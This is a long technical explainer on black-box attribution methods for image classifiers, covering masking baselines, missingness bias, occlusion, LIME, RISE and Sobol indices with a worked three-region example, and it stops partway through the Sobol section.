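# Black-box attribution for image models: masking, Shapley values and faithfulness compared with gradient saliency

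## What image attribution asks, and what access to the model it needs

Image attribution techniques score the parts of a picture by how much they mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The result is usually a heat map laid over the picture, called an attribution map or saliency map. Engineers use these maps to diagnose errors and check whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue, and auditors use them to inspect a system from outside.

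An image classifier takes in an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, commonly a probability between 0 and 1. Here f(x) denotes the score of one chosen class on the image x. Attribution aims to identify which parts of x that score depended on, and the answer can differ between classes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains the predictions of Google's Inception network on one picture. The network's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and the paper shows a separate map for each. The electric-guitar map highlighted the fretboard, which plausibly explains why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

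Wrong predictions are often the ones worth explaining. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), asked why ResNet50, a standard image network, found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and they suspect that the training data held few black sheep. The method can also explain scores from models other than classifiers. They applied it to a captioning model, where the score was the probability of the next word.

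An attribution map explains a model's prediction for one image only. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, distinguishes such local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

People hope that an attribution map will reveal when a classifier relies on the wrong cue, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in an experiment. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing any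 maps, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had planted the flaw and chosen examples that illustrated it, so the result applies to cues as obvious as this one.

A map is faithful when it reflects what the model relied on. A map that marks what a person would have pointed to looks right, but it is unfaithful if the model used a different cue. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, comparing the map with a hand-drawn box around the car penalises the map for correctly showing the road.

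### Regions instead of pixels

A common input size for classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. Most masking methods divide the image into a few dozen regions, mask whole regions at a time and give each region one score, instead of scoring every pixel separately. A region may be a square patch or a superpixel, which is a cluster of adjacent pixels of similar colour or brightness. By default, LIME makes superpixels with an algorithm that treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). Each pixel belongs to exactly one superpixel.

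The plainest reason to mask regions rather than single pixels is to reduce computation, usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one evaluation of the model on one input. Covering each pixel in turn would take more than 50,000 forward passes, and the loss of a single pixel would rarely change the score noticeably. Regions also matter in combination, and n regions have 2ⁿ possible subsets. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts each classification image into 50 superpixels, which gives about 10¹⁵ subsets; at a thousand queries a second, testing them all would take about 35,000 years. With single pixels, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Coarse regions still leave too many subsets to test exhaustively, but they make a sample of the subsets informative. By default, LIME sends 1,000 masked images to the model for a picture of roughly 100 superpixels.

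Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can also have adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values can cause large changes in the model's confidence. RISE therefore draws its random masks on a grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, though it still outputs a score for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no reader can take in an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features each carry some weight.

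Grouping pixels into superpixels makes the scores depend on where the borders run. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a toy detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the borders split the shape among p superpixels, each received a score of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, or roughly a half for two superpixels and a quarter for three, even though the detector stayed the same. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which proposes letting users draw superpixels by hand, reports that automatic segmentation fails on noisy images and partly hidden objects, and that noise can change which areas LIME marks as relevant. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no list of present and absent superpixels can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

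### Three regions and eight scores

A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a classifier has a class "sled dog", and a photograph contains three regions: the dog's head (H), its body (B) and its harness (N). The value function v(S) is the score for "sled dog" when the picture keeps only the regions in the set S and a neutral filling, called the baseline, covers the others. Three regions have eight subsets, so eight forward passes are enough to compute v for every subset.

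| Regions kept | Score for "sled dog" |
|---|---|
| none | v(none) = 0 |
| head | v(H) = 0.6 |
| body | v(B) = 0.5 |
| harness | v(N) = 0.1 |
| head and body | v(HB) = 0.6 |
| head and harness | v(HN) = 0.9 |
| body and harness | v(BN) = 0.7 |
| head, body and harness | v(HBN) = 0.9 |

The head and body are partly redundant. Each gives a substantial score alone, but together they reach only 0.6, no more than the head alone. The harness is nearly useless alone and helps most alongside other regions. Adding it to the head raises the score to 0.9, as high as the complete picture. A real classifier might produce such numbers if any clear view of a dog made "sled dog" plausible and the harness then ruled out other kinds of dog. An attribution has to reduce these eight numbers to three, one for each region, and there is more than one defensible way to divide the credit when regions are redundant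 or work together.

### The families of methods

Gu and colleagues sort attribution methods into four families. Perturbation methods cover regions one at a time (single occlusion) or in random combinations, and score each region by how the model's output changes. Shapley methods, from cooperative game theory, average how much a region adds to the output over all the orders in which regions could be added to the image. Gradient and activation methods use the model's internal quantities to trace the output back to pixels or to positions in an inner layer. Direct search tests candidate sets of regions on the model and builds an ordering from the best-performing sets, without first giving each region a fixed score.

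Only the gradient and activation methods need access to the model's internals. The other three families only need a way to submit altered images and read the model's output, though how much output the model returns varies a good deal.

### Degrees of access

| Access | What the user can read | What attribution can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | Weights, activations, gradients and all outputs | Every family of methods |
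| Output probabilities | A score for each class | Masking, Shapley and search methods, with a score that registers small changes |
| Top label only | The name of the winning class | The same three families, with a score of either 1 or 0 |
| Text only | A caption or a reply in words | The same three families, once the user has turned the words into a number |

In image attribution research, the first row counts as white-box access and the other three as black-box access. Papers on AI audits define black-box access more narrowly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, together with partial views of a model's activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classes log-probabilities as grey-box.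 The RISE paper calls RISE a black-box method, but it reads a class probability for every masked image. An auditor whose contract promises black-box access may therefore not receive the probabilities that RISE needs.

Losing the probabilities can hide a feature's effect. In the sled dog example, suppose the interface returns only a label, which is "sled dog" whenever the score is 0.5 or more. Every set that contains the head or the body then gets that label, while the empty picture and the harness alone do not. Adding the harness never changes the label, so someone who sees only labels can't detect any of its effect, including the rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

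Some methods need only the label. LIME's definition allows f(x) to be a yes-or-no indicator instead of a probability. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses a smallest set of pixels that is enough by itself to reproduce the original top label, and gives algorithms that approximate its explanations through queries alone. ReX, a related tool described in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), grades parts of the image by the size of the set they belong to. A part that suffices alone gets a responsibility of 1, and each member of a smallest sufficient set of five gets 1/5. Such methods can show which parts are enough to keep the label, but not how strongly the model favored it, unless the interface also returns a confidence.

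Text-only access adds a step, because the user has to turn replies into a score. With a chat model that accepts pictures, the user can ask what the picture shows and record whether the reply names a sled dog. If replies vary between runs, the share that name it can stand in for a probability, but running each masked image twenty times takes twenty times as many queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that, in evaluations generally, log-probabilities let an evaluator estimate directly what would otherwise take repeated sampling. Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

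Customers of commercial services usually have the access described in one of the lower three rows. According to its documentation, Google Cloud's image-labelling service returns ten labels by default, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. That is enough for masking methods, but when a mask pushes the class of interest out of the returned list, the customer learns only that its score has dropped below those of the returned labels.

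Outside auditors often have no better access. Casper and colleagues reviewed the voluntary external audits of leading AI systems in early 2024 and found that, as far as was publicly known, they had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators were still often restricted to black-box access, with days rather than weeks to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers decide what third parties receive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means. These accounts concern general-purpose models and mostly tests other than attribution, but an auditor gets the same interface whatever the test. Gradient maps would be technically feasible under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor sends analyses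 to run on the developer's servers and the weights never leave those servers.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor loses without access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues argue that explanations based on altering inputs are often misleading and can fail to identify causal relationships between input features and output, and that gradients would give auditors more tools to choose from. They cite earlier studies for this and run no comparison of their own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model but defends it as the necessary minimum, partly because query results necessarily match how the system behaves in practice. This defence only partly applies to attribution. Queries show how the model responds to the images it receives, but a photograph with regions greyed out is not an image it would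 normally receive, and the grey itself may affect the response.

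## Removing part of an image

To get the eight scores in the sled dog example, someone has to take regions out of a photograph. Most classifiers need a value for every pixel, so in practice taking a region out means painting over it. Let x be the photograph, x₀ the baseline image that supplies the paint, and m(S) a mask that equals 1 at every pixel of the regions in S and 0 everywhere else. The altered image, with all multiplication done pixel by pixel, is

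x_S = m(S) · x + (1 − m(S)) · x₀

and the value function is the model's score for that image, v(S) = f(x_S). On a brightness scale from 0 to 255 with a mid-grey baseline, a harness pixel of brightness 200 stays at 200 if S contains the harness and becomes 128 if it doesn't. When S contains every region, x_S is the photograph itself. When S is empty, v is the score of the bare baseline. The example sets that score to 0, but a real classifier usually spreads some probability over all its classes even for a blank grey picture.

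Changing the baseline can change every score except the one for the complete photograph. Suppose removed parts were filled with black, and a black patch across a dog's chest happened to resemble a harness. The score for head and body might then be 0.8 instead of 0.6, and removing the harness from the full picture would seem to lower the score by 0.1 instead of 0.3.

No colour avoids the problem. Black may be harmless in a collection of white digits on a black background, but photographs have no such empty colour. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) write in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that a grey pixel indicates a grey colour and not "no information". They also show that noise isn't neutral. The image classifier VGG19 gave a photograph of a bird a score of 0.44 for "ptarmigan". The score fell to 0.19 when random values replaced part of the bird and to 0.16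 when they replaced a piece of background, so a map built from these two numbers would rank the background above the bird. Yi and colleagues explain that the noisy picture is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and that classifiers tend to lose confidence on such pictures whatever the noise covers. We can't tell from one photograph how often this happens.

### What can take a region's place

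| Way of removing | What fills the gap | What it assumes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, grey or the dataset's average colour | The colour is no evidence for or against any class | Queries |
| Noise | Random pixel values | The model treats noise as an absence of content | Queries |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | The evidence lies in fine detail | Queries |
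| Borrowed content | The same area cut from other images | The region is independent of the rest of the picture | Queries and a set of images |
| Averaging over plausible content | Many fillings that fit the kept regions | Someone can model which contents go together | Queries and a generator |
| Single inpainting | One generated filling | One filling can stand for all the plausible ones | Queries and a generator |
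| Dropping tokens | Nothing | The model copes with an incomplete set of patches | Control of the forward pass |
| Training on masked images | A constant that the model learns to read as "missing" | The retrained model still resembles the original | The ability to retrain the model |
| Surrogate model | A constant that a second model learns to read as "missing" | The second model imitates the first | Queries, images and computing power |

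Covert and colleagues set a minimum condition for removal: two images that agree on the kept regions must get the same value, whatever the removed regions contained. Blur fails this condition because a blurred mountain keeps its rough shape, which still affects the score. A mask cut along superpixel borders has a milder form of this problem, because the outline of the hole follows the outline of what was removed.

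Dropping tokens works only on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers recording its content and position. The later layers pass information among the tokens and accept any number of them, so a user can delete the tokens of unwanted patches and run the rest through those layers. This takes more than black-box access, because the user has to intervene partway through the forward pass and a black-box interface accepts only images.

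Retraining also requires more than black-box access. A surrogate model is a borderline case because it can learn from the original model's outputs on complete images, which are available through queries. But every masked score then comes from the surrogate, so the attribution map describes the original model only as well as the surrogate imitates it.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues treat the filling, which determines how features are removed, as one of three choices that together define a removal-based explanation. The second choice is which behaviour of the model to examine. This is usually the score for one class on one image, but some methods use the model's error on that image or its average error over a dataset. The third is how to summarise each feature's influence, because there are 2ⁿ scores, one for each subset of the features, which is too many to read.

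Many of the 26 methods are closely related. Single occlusion, RISE and LIME for images all paint over regions with fixed values and examine the score of one class, and they differ only in how they summarize the results. Prediction difference analysis, a later method, differs from single occlusion only in that it averages over random fillings instead of using fixed values. The choices of removal method, model output and summary are independent, so researchers can recombine them. Covert and colleagues ran 80 combinations, 68 of them new, on census records, handwritten digits and breast cancer data.

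The framework helps explain why two maps of the same picture disagree. In the sled dog example, removing the harness from the complete picture lowers the score by 0.3, while adding it to a blank picture raises the score by only 0.1. Both cases use the same filling and score, so the difference comes from the summary. With the black filling, removing the harness from the complete picture lowers the score by 0.1 instead of 0.3, and that difference comes from the filling alone. Gradient methods fall outside the framework because they consider infinitesimal changes to pixels and remove nothing.

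### Does probability single out one way?

Covert and colleagues also argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This distribution covers everything the missing regions might plausibly have contained, given the regions that remain.

The argument starts from what a classifier's output means. If f(x) estimates the probability of a class given the whole image, then v(S) ought to estimate the probability given only the kept regions. The laws of probability tie the two together. The probability given a part is the average of the probabilities given each possible completion of that part, weighted by how likely each completion is:

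v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here X is a random image, and the average is over images whose regions in S match the photograph. Suppose half of all pictures with this head and body also show a harness and score 0.9, while the other half show plain fur and score 0.6. Then v(HB) is 0.75, and removing the harness lowers the score by 0.15.

Their proof is narrower than the headline claim, because it shows that exactly one removal rule is consistent with any given distribution over images, but not which distribution to use. The distribution of real images gives conditional averaging. A distribution in which every pixel varies independently fills in each removed pixel separately, regardless of the kept regions. Covert and colleagues accept that even a constant colour is consistent with some distribution, one in which every pixel always has the baseline value. This case is strained, since the kept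 part of any real photograph would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule would involve dividing zero by zero unless one also assumed that pixels are independent. Still, the axioms alone don't rule out black squares. Choosing the distribution of real images depends on a judgement about what an explanation should describe.

Covert and colleagues support conditional averaging with psychology as well as mathematics. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who imagine how a bad event might have gone otherwise tend to undo its surprising features, and conditional averaging likewise gives more weight to likely alternatives. This is a reason to expect people to find such explanations natural, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

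Conditional averaging can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a classifier ignores snow completely, so that repainting the snow never changes its score. In real photographs, snow and harnesses often occur together. If a picture keeps only the snow, many of its plausible completions contain a harnessed dog, so the average score rises and the snow gets credit even though the model never used it. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people who want to know how a model calculates its predictions may prefer interventional approaches, in which the filling does not depend on the kept regions. Such fillings avoid crediting the snow, but they clash with their surroundings and produce unnatural pictures, which brings back the problem of the ptarmigan. For a model trained only on natural images, no filling in the table avoids both faults.

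By the same formula, replacing a region with its average colour gives the conditional average of the model's score if the regions are independent and the score is a linear function of the pixels. Covert and colleagues note that these assumptions rarely hold together, especially for the complex models that people want explained.

### Inpainting and its critics

The exact conditional distribution of photographs is unknown, so researchers approximate it with generative models that fill the hole with realistic content. The main objection is that what the generator has learned affects the result. If the harness is removed from a photo of a husky on a snowy track, the generator may paint it back in, so the score stays at 0.9 and the harness appears unimportant. The generator may also add something that was never there, such as a second dog, and the map then reflects the addition.

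Yi and colleagues reply that the fault lies in using a single filling. An inpainter that always returns the same picture doesn't average over possible fillings, however realistic that picture is. Their generator predicts several versions of an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the surrounding 24 by 24 pixels, and they average the classifier's outputs over these versions. On the ptarmigan photograph, replacing background this way barely changed the score, and the resulting map highlighted the bird.

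Averaging reduces the effect of invented content, since an odd addition in one sample carries little weight among many. It helps less with restored evidence. Yi and colleagues explain that a patch scores highly under their method only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. A small patch in the middle of a harness strap is easy to predict, so it scores low however much the classifier depends on it. The method therefore measures what a region adds beyond its neighbours, which may mislead someone who wants to know whether the model used the harness at all. Using ten samples per mask also requires ten times as many forward passes as using one.

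The evidence that inpainting improves maps is mixed. Covert and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and Nguyen, who added a generator to several existing methods and saw gains on many measures. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found no major improvement in how well their maps located objects. With a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% without infilling, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two neural inpainters. One of those inpainters improved a different score, which rewards small regions that the classifier still recognises when cropped and enlarged. Localisation is a weak test of faithfulness, as the example of the car and the road showed. Phang and colleagues also trained a separate network to produce the masks from the classifier's internal activations, so their figures don't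 apply directly to methods that only query the classifier.

### When the model reacts to the mask

Errors caused by the filling are called missingness bias, which Jain, Salman and colleagues established in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so can't accept an image with a hole in it. The other was ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 196 patches for an image of the usual size. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

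Removing half of each image at random shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. The transformer's predictions remained almost as evenly spread across the classes as before.

A changed prediction isn't necessarily an error, because the mask may have hidden the object. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the least salient patches first, using an ordinary saliency map as a rough guide, and the ResNet's predictions still changed quickly. They also measured how closely each new prediction was related in meaning to the old one. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the image, while the transformer's remained relevant. In one example, the transformer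 classified a partly removed flatworm as a sea slug, while the ResNet's predictions included a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling.

Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, or with a random colour for each image or each pixel, did not remove the bias. It also appeared with superpixels, other convolutional networks and other patch sizes, though very large patches reduced it. Blurring reduced it too, but people could still roughly make out the class of a completely blurred image, so blurring had not removed all the information about the class.

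These errors carry over into attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which fits a weight to each region from the model's scores on many randomly masked copies of an image. They repeated it with eight baseline colours, covering every combination of full and zero red, green and blue. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the two lists of top-ranked patches. The ResNet's lists overlapped barely more than random lists would. The transformer's lists matched perfectly, but only because token dropping uses no baseline colour, so this doesn't show that its maps are correct.

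They then tested whether the maps identified patches that mattered by removing the k highest-scoring patches and measuring how often the prediction changed, a test called top-k ablation. For each network they tried four maps: its own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of the other architecture, and a random map. On the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own map changed predictions most often, followed by the other transformer's map, while the ResNet's map and the random map had little effect.

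The ResNet's LIME maps may not have been worthless. The test blacks out patches, and if any set of black squares changes the network's answer, the test can't tell a good map from a bad one. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches missing from every training picture, the new ResNet kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and its own map now beat the other three. The transformer behaved much as before. So the original test had been failing, but the retrained ResNet is a different network, and what holds for its maps may not hold for those of the first.

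Token dropping only partly explains the transformer's results. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer as well, it still showed far less bias than the ResNet, though more than with dropped tokens. This may be encouraging for someone who can only query a transformer and so cannot drop its tokens.

### Later measurements and corrections

Using a vision transformer does not by itself prevent masking from biasing predictions. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a larger vision transformer on brain scans. The model correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

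One measure of the bias from masking compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete images. If p′(c) is the share of masked images that get class c and p(c) the share of complete ones, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p′(c) · log(p′(c)/p(c)). It is zero when the shares match. For a two-class model that labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, it is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The measure would also be zero if masking changed equal numbers of predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" and from "tumour" to "healthy". It counts a change to "healthy" as bias even when the mask hid the tumour.

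Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets. They train W and b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the model's prediction for the complete image. This means fitting six numbers for two classes and about a million for a thousand classes, in which case Sridhar and colleagues recommend a sparser W to avoid overfitting. Because the bias grows with the share of the image removed, they fit a separate correction for each share. By their measure, MCal often did better than retraining the model or changing its architecture, and LIME maps made from the corrected brain-scan model picked out regions that better preserved the original prediction when kept alone.

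That success comes partly from training MCal to reproduce the prediction for the complete image whatever the mask covers, even when it hides the tumour. MCal may therefore also reduce changes that an attribution should show. The resulting map explains the corrected model rather than the original. For black-box users, MCal is more practical than retraining because it needs only a score for every class, not access to the weights. An interface that returns only a short list of labels doesn't provide enough information.

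*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also drops tokens, deleting one at a time and recording the change in the score. It cites missingness bias as the reason for not painting over patches. Deletion may not be neutral either. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), several pre-trained transformers develop a few tokens with unusually large values, mostly in uniform background. The summary token, from which the class is usually read, directs much of its attention to these tokens. Deleting one could therefore change the score even if its patch shows only plain background. This is an inference from the role these tokens play, but it is a reason to test token dropping on each model before relying on it.

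A model may behave differently on masked images than on ordinary ones, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that a developer can exploit this to hide what the model relies on.

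## Scoring regions by occlusion and random masks

After choosing a filling, the user must decide which masked images to send to the model and how to turn the returned scores into one number per region. The simplest scheme hides one region at a time. Random-mask methods hide many regions at once and combine the results, so they also test each region while others are missing.

### Sliding-window occlusion

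Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), tested whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture, ran the classifier at each position and mapped the probability of the correct class. Low values mark places where the square hid something the prediction depended on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

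They also recorded activity in an inner layer, which requires white-box access, and the two records sometimes differed. On a picture of a car, the strongest inner feature responded to text on the car, while the output was most sensitive to the wheel. They showed only three pictures, so the experiment illustrates what occlusion can reveal but can't establish how often classifiers rely on the object itself.

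Later versions usually report the drop in the score when one region is missing:

a(i) = v(all regions) − v(all regions except i)

In the sled dog example, hiding the head lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, hiding the harness lowers it to 0.6, and hiding the body leaves it at 0.9, so their attributions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0. The body's attribution is 0 because occlusion hides one region at a time, and the head and harness are enough to reach 0.9 without the body. But hiding the head and body together lowers the score by 0.8, four times the sum of their separate drops. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face, where hiding one feature may barely matter but hiding two together may change the prediction substantially.

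Occlusion takes little compute. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with their own method, using a square 64 pixels wide that they moved 8 pixels at a time. On an image 224 pixels wide, that gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 forward passes, if the square stays inside the frame.

The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the gradient method of the same name, includes occlusion maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and describes 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Yi and colleagues found that the most useful patch size varies by image.

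Yi and colleagues object that subtracting probabilities has no sound theoretical basis, and some variants compare log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.54 to 0.45 are both drops of 0.09 in probability, but with natural logarithms they are drops of 2.4 and 0.36 in log-odds. If two regions in different pictures caused these falls, they would score the same by probability, but the first would score almost seven times higher by log-odds.

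### LIME

LIME replaces single removals with a regression. For images, its standard software works as follows:

1. Cut the picture into d superpixels.
2. Toss a fair coin for each superpixel. Keep it on heads and paint it with its own average colour on tails. Repeat this to make n masked images.
3. Run the model on every masked image.
4. Give each masked image a weight that is higher the more of the original it keeps.
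5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of superpixels present.

Let z_ij be 1 if masked image i keeps superpixel j and 0 if it doesn't, let y_i be the model's score for that image and let π_i be the weight. The fit chooses an intercept β₀ and one coefficient β_j per superpixel to minimise

Σ_i π_i · (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j · z_ij)² + λ · Σ_j β_j²

The last term, a ridge penalty, discourages large coefficients. It has little effect with the default settings because there are far more samples than superpixels. The coefficients β_j are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a sparse version, which selects a small number K of superpixels with the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero) and then fits only those by least squares. They used K = 10 for the guitar and Labrador picture.

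A LIME display usually highlights the five or so superpixels with the highest positive coefficients. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that LIME gives no rule for how many to show, and that only the ratios between coefficients are meaningful.

The default filling, which paints a superpixel with its average colour, can hide an important region. If the superpixel is already almost one colour, the filling barely changes the picture, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that the superpixel's coefficient may then be near zero even though the model depends on it. A plain red harness would probably be missed for this reason.

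Suppose first that every masked image has the same weight and every on-off pattern is equally likely. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, without the ridge penalty, each coefficient is then twice the difference between the average score with the region kept and the overall average, which equals the average with the region kept minus the average with it removed. The four sets that include the head have scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.75. The four without it average 0.325, so the head's coefficient is 0.425. The body gets 0.275 and the harness 0.225.

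The body now gets credit because half of the masks hide the head. Adding the body raises the score by 0.5 when the head and harness are both hidden, by 0.6 when only the head is hidden, and by 0 when the head is visible. The average over all four combinations of head and harness is 0.275.

A linear model can't represent this redundancy. It predicts 0.775 for head and body together, when the true score is 0.6, and 1.0 for the complete picture, when the true score is 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, even close to the image. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the user the result. In the sled dog example, the fit accounts for 79% of the variance in the scores.

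LIME's weights change the answer. By default, the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √s)² / (2ν²))

where s is the share of superpixels kept and ν, the kernel width, is 0.25. With three regions, the complete picture has weight 1, a picture with one region missing 0.76, a picture with two missing 0.24, and the empty picture almost nothing. Refitting the eight scores with these weights, and without the ridge penalty, gives 0.32 for the head, 0.14 for the body and 0.27 for the harness. The harness has overtaken the body, so a display of the top two regions would now show the head and harness instead of the head and body. If ν shrinks towards zero, only the complete picture and the three single removals count, and the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 0.2, 0 and 0.3. The kernel width therefore decides how far LIME resembles occlusion, and the model's scores give no reason to prefer one width.

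The weights are meant to make the explanation local, but few of the samples are close to the original. If each of 100 superpixels is kept with probability one half, the chance that a masked image keeps 80 or more is below one in a billion. Nearly every sample has lost about half the picture, so missingness bias could be large. Ribeiro and colleagues had described a different scheme, which randomly chooses how many superpixels to keep as well as which ones, and so produces some nearly complete images. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable variant, agrees with Garreau and Mardaoui that the image version makes every on-off pattern equally likely.

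### RISE

RISE fits no model. It defines the importance of a pixel u as the expected score of a randomly masked image, given that the mask keeps u:

S(u) = E[ f(x · M) | M(u) = 1 ]

M is a random mask, and x · M is the image with its removed pixels set to black. If the masked images that keep u tend to score highly, u is probably important.

Petsiuk and colleagues turn this definition into something they can compute from queries. Written as a sum over all possible masks m, it is

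S(u) = Σ_m f(x · m) · P(M = m | M(u) = 1)

By the definition of conditional probability, the last factor equals P(M = m and M(u) = 1) divided by P(M(u) = 1). The numerator is P(M = m) if the mask m keeps u and zero if it doesn't, which is the same as m(u) · P(M = m). The denominator is the average value of the mask at u, E[M(u)]. Therefore

S(u) = (1 / E[M(u)]) · Σ_m f(x · m) · m(u) · P(M = m)

There are too many masks to sum over, so RISE draws N of them at random. Likely masks turn up more often, which takes care of the factor P(M = m), and the estimate becomes

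S(u) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(u)])) · Σ_i f(x · M_i) · M_i(u)

The map is thus a weighted sum of the masks, where each mask's weight is the model's score for the image with that mask applied.

With all eight masks of the sled dog picture equally likely, the head scores (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9) / (8 × 0.5) = 0.75, the body 0.675 and the harness 0.65. Most of each score is a shared offset of 0.5375, the model's average score over all eight masks, which a region with no effect would also receive. Only the differences between scores in a RISE map are therefore meaningful. Subtracting the offset leaves 0.2125, 0.1375 and 0.1125, so the harness counts for about half as much as the head, even though their raw scores are close. Doubling these numbers gives the coefficients of the unweighted linear fit, so on the same regions and masks, RISE and a LIME fit with flat weights contain the same information about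 the regions' relative importance.

In practice the two methods use different masks. RISE makes each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels, the width of one cell, in each direction.

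The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks from 2^50,176 to 2^49, or about 560 trillion. The interpolation avoids sharp edges that the model might react to and makes the final map smooth. The shifts move the cell borders from mask to mask, so the map isn't tied to one grid. Interpolation leaves many pixels only dimmed, so the derivation above, which assumes that a mask keeps or removes each pixel completely, no longer holds exactly. A half-dimmed pixel receives half of the mask's weight.

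Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. They acknowledge the amount of computation this requires and suggest choosing masks more intelligently as future work.

### Sobol indices and HSIC

Fel and colleagues replaced the average score with its variance. Sobol indices, a tool from the analysis of physical and economic models, divide the variance of an output among the inputs that cause it. If M_i is the random mask value of region i, the first-order index is the share of the variance that region i explains alone:

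S_i = Var( E[f | M_i] ) / Var(f)

The total index adds every interaction in which the region takes part. It is the average variance that remains when all the other regions are fixed, again as a share of the whole:

T_i = E[ Var(f | all M except M_i) ] / Var(f)

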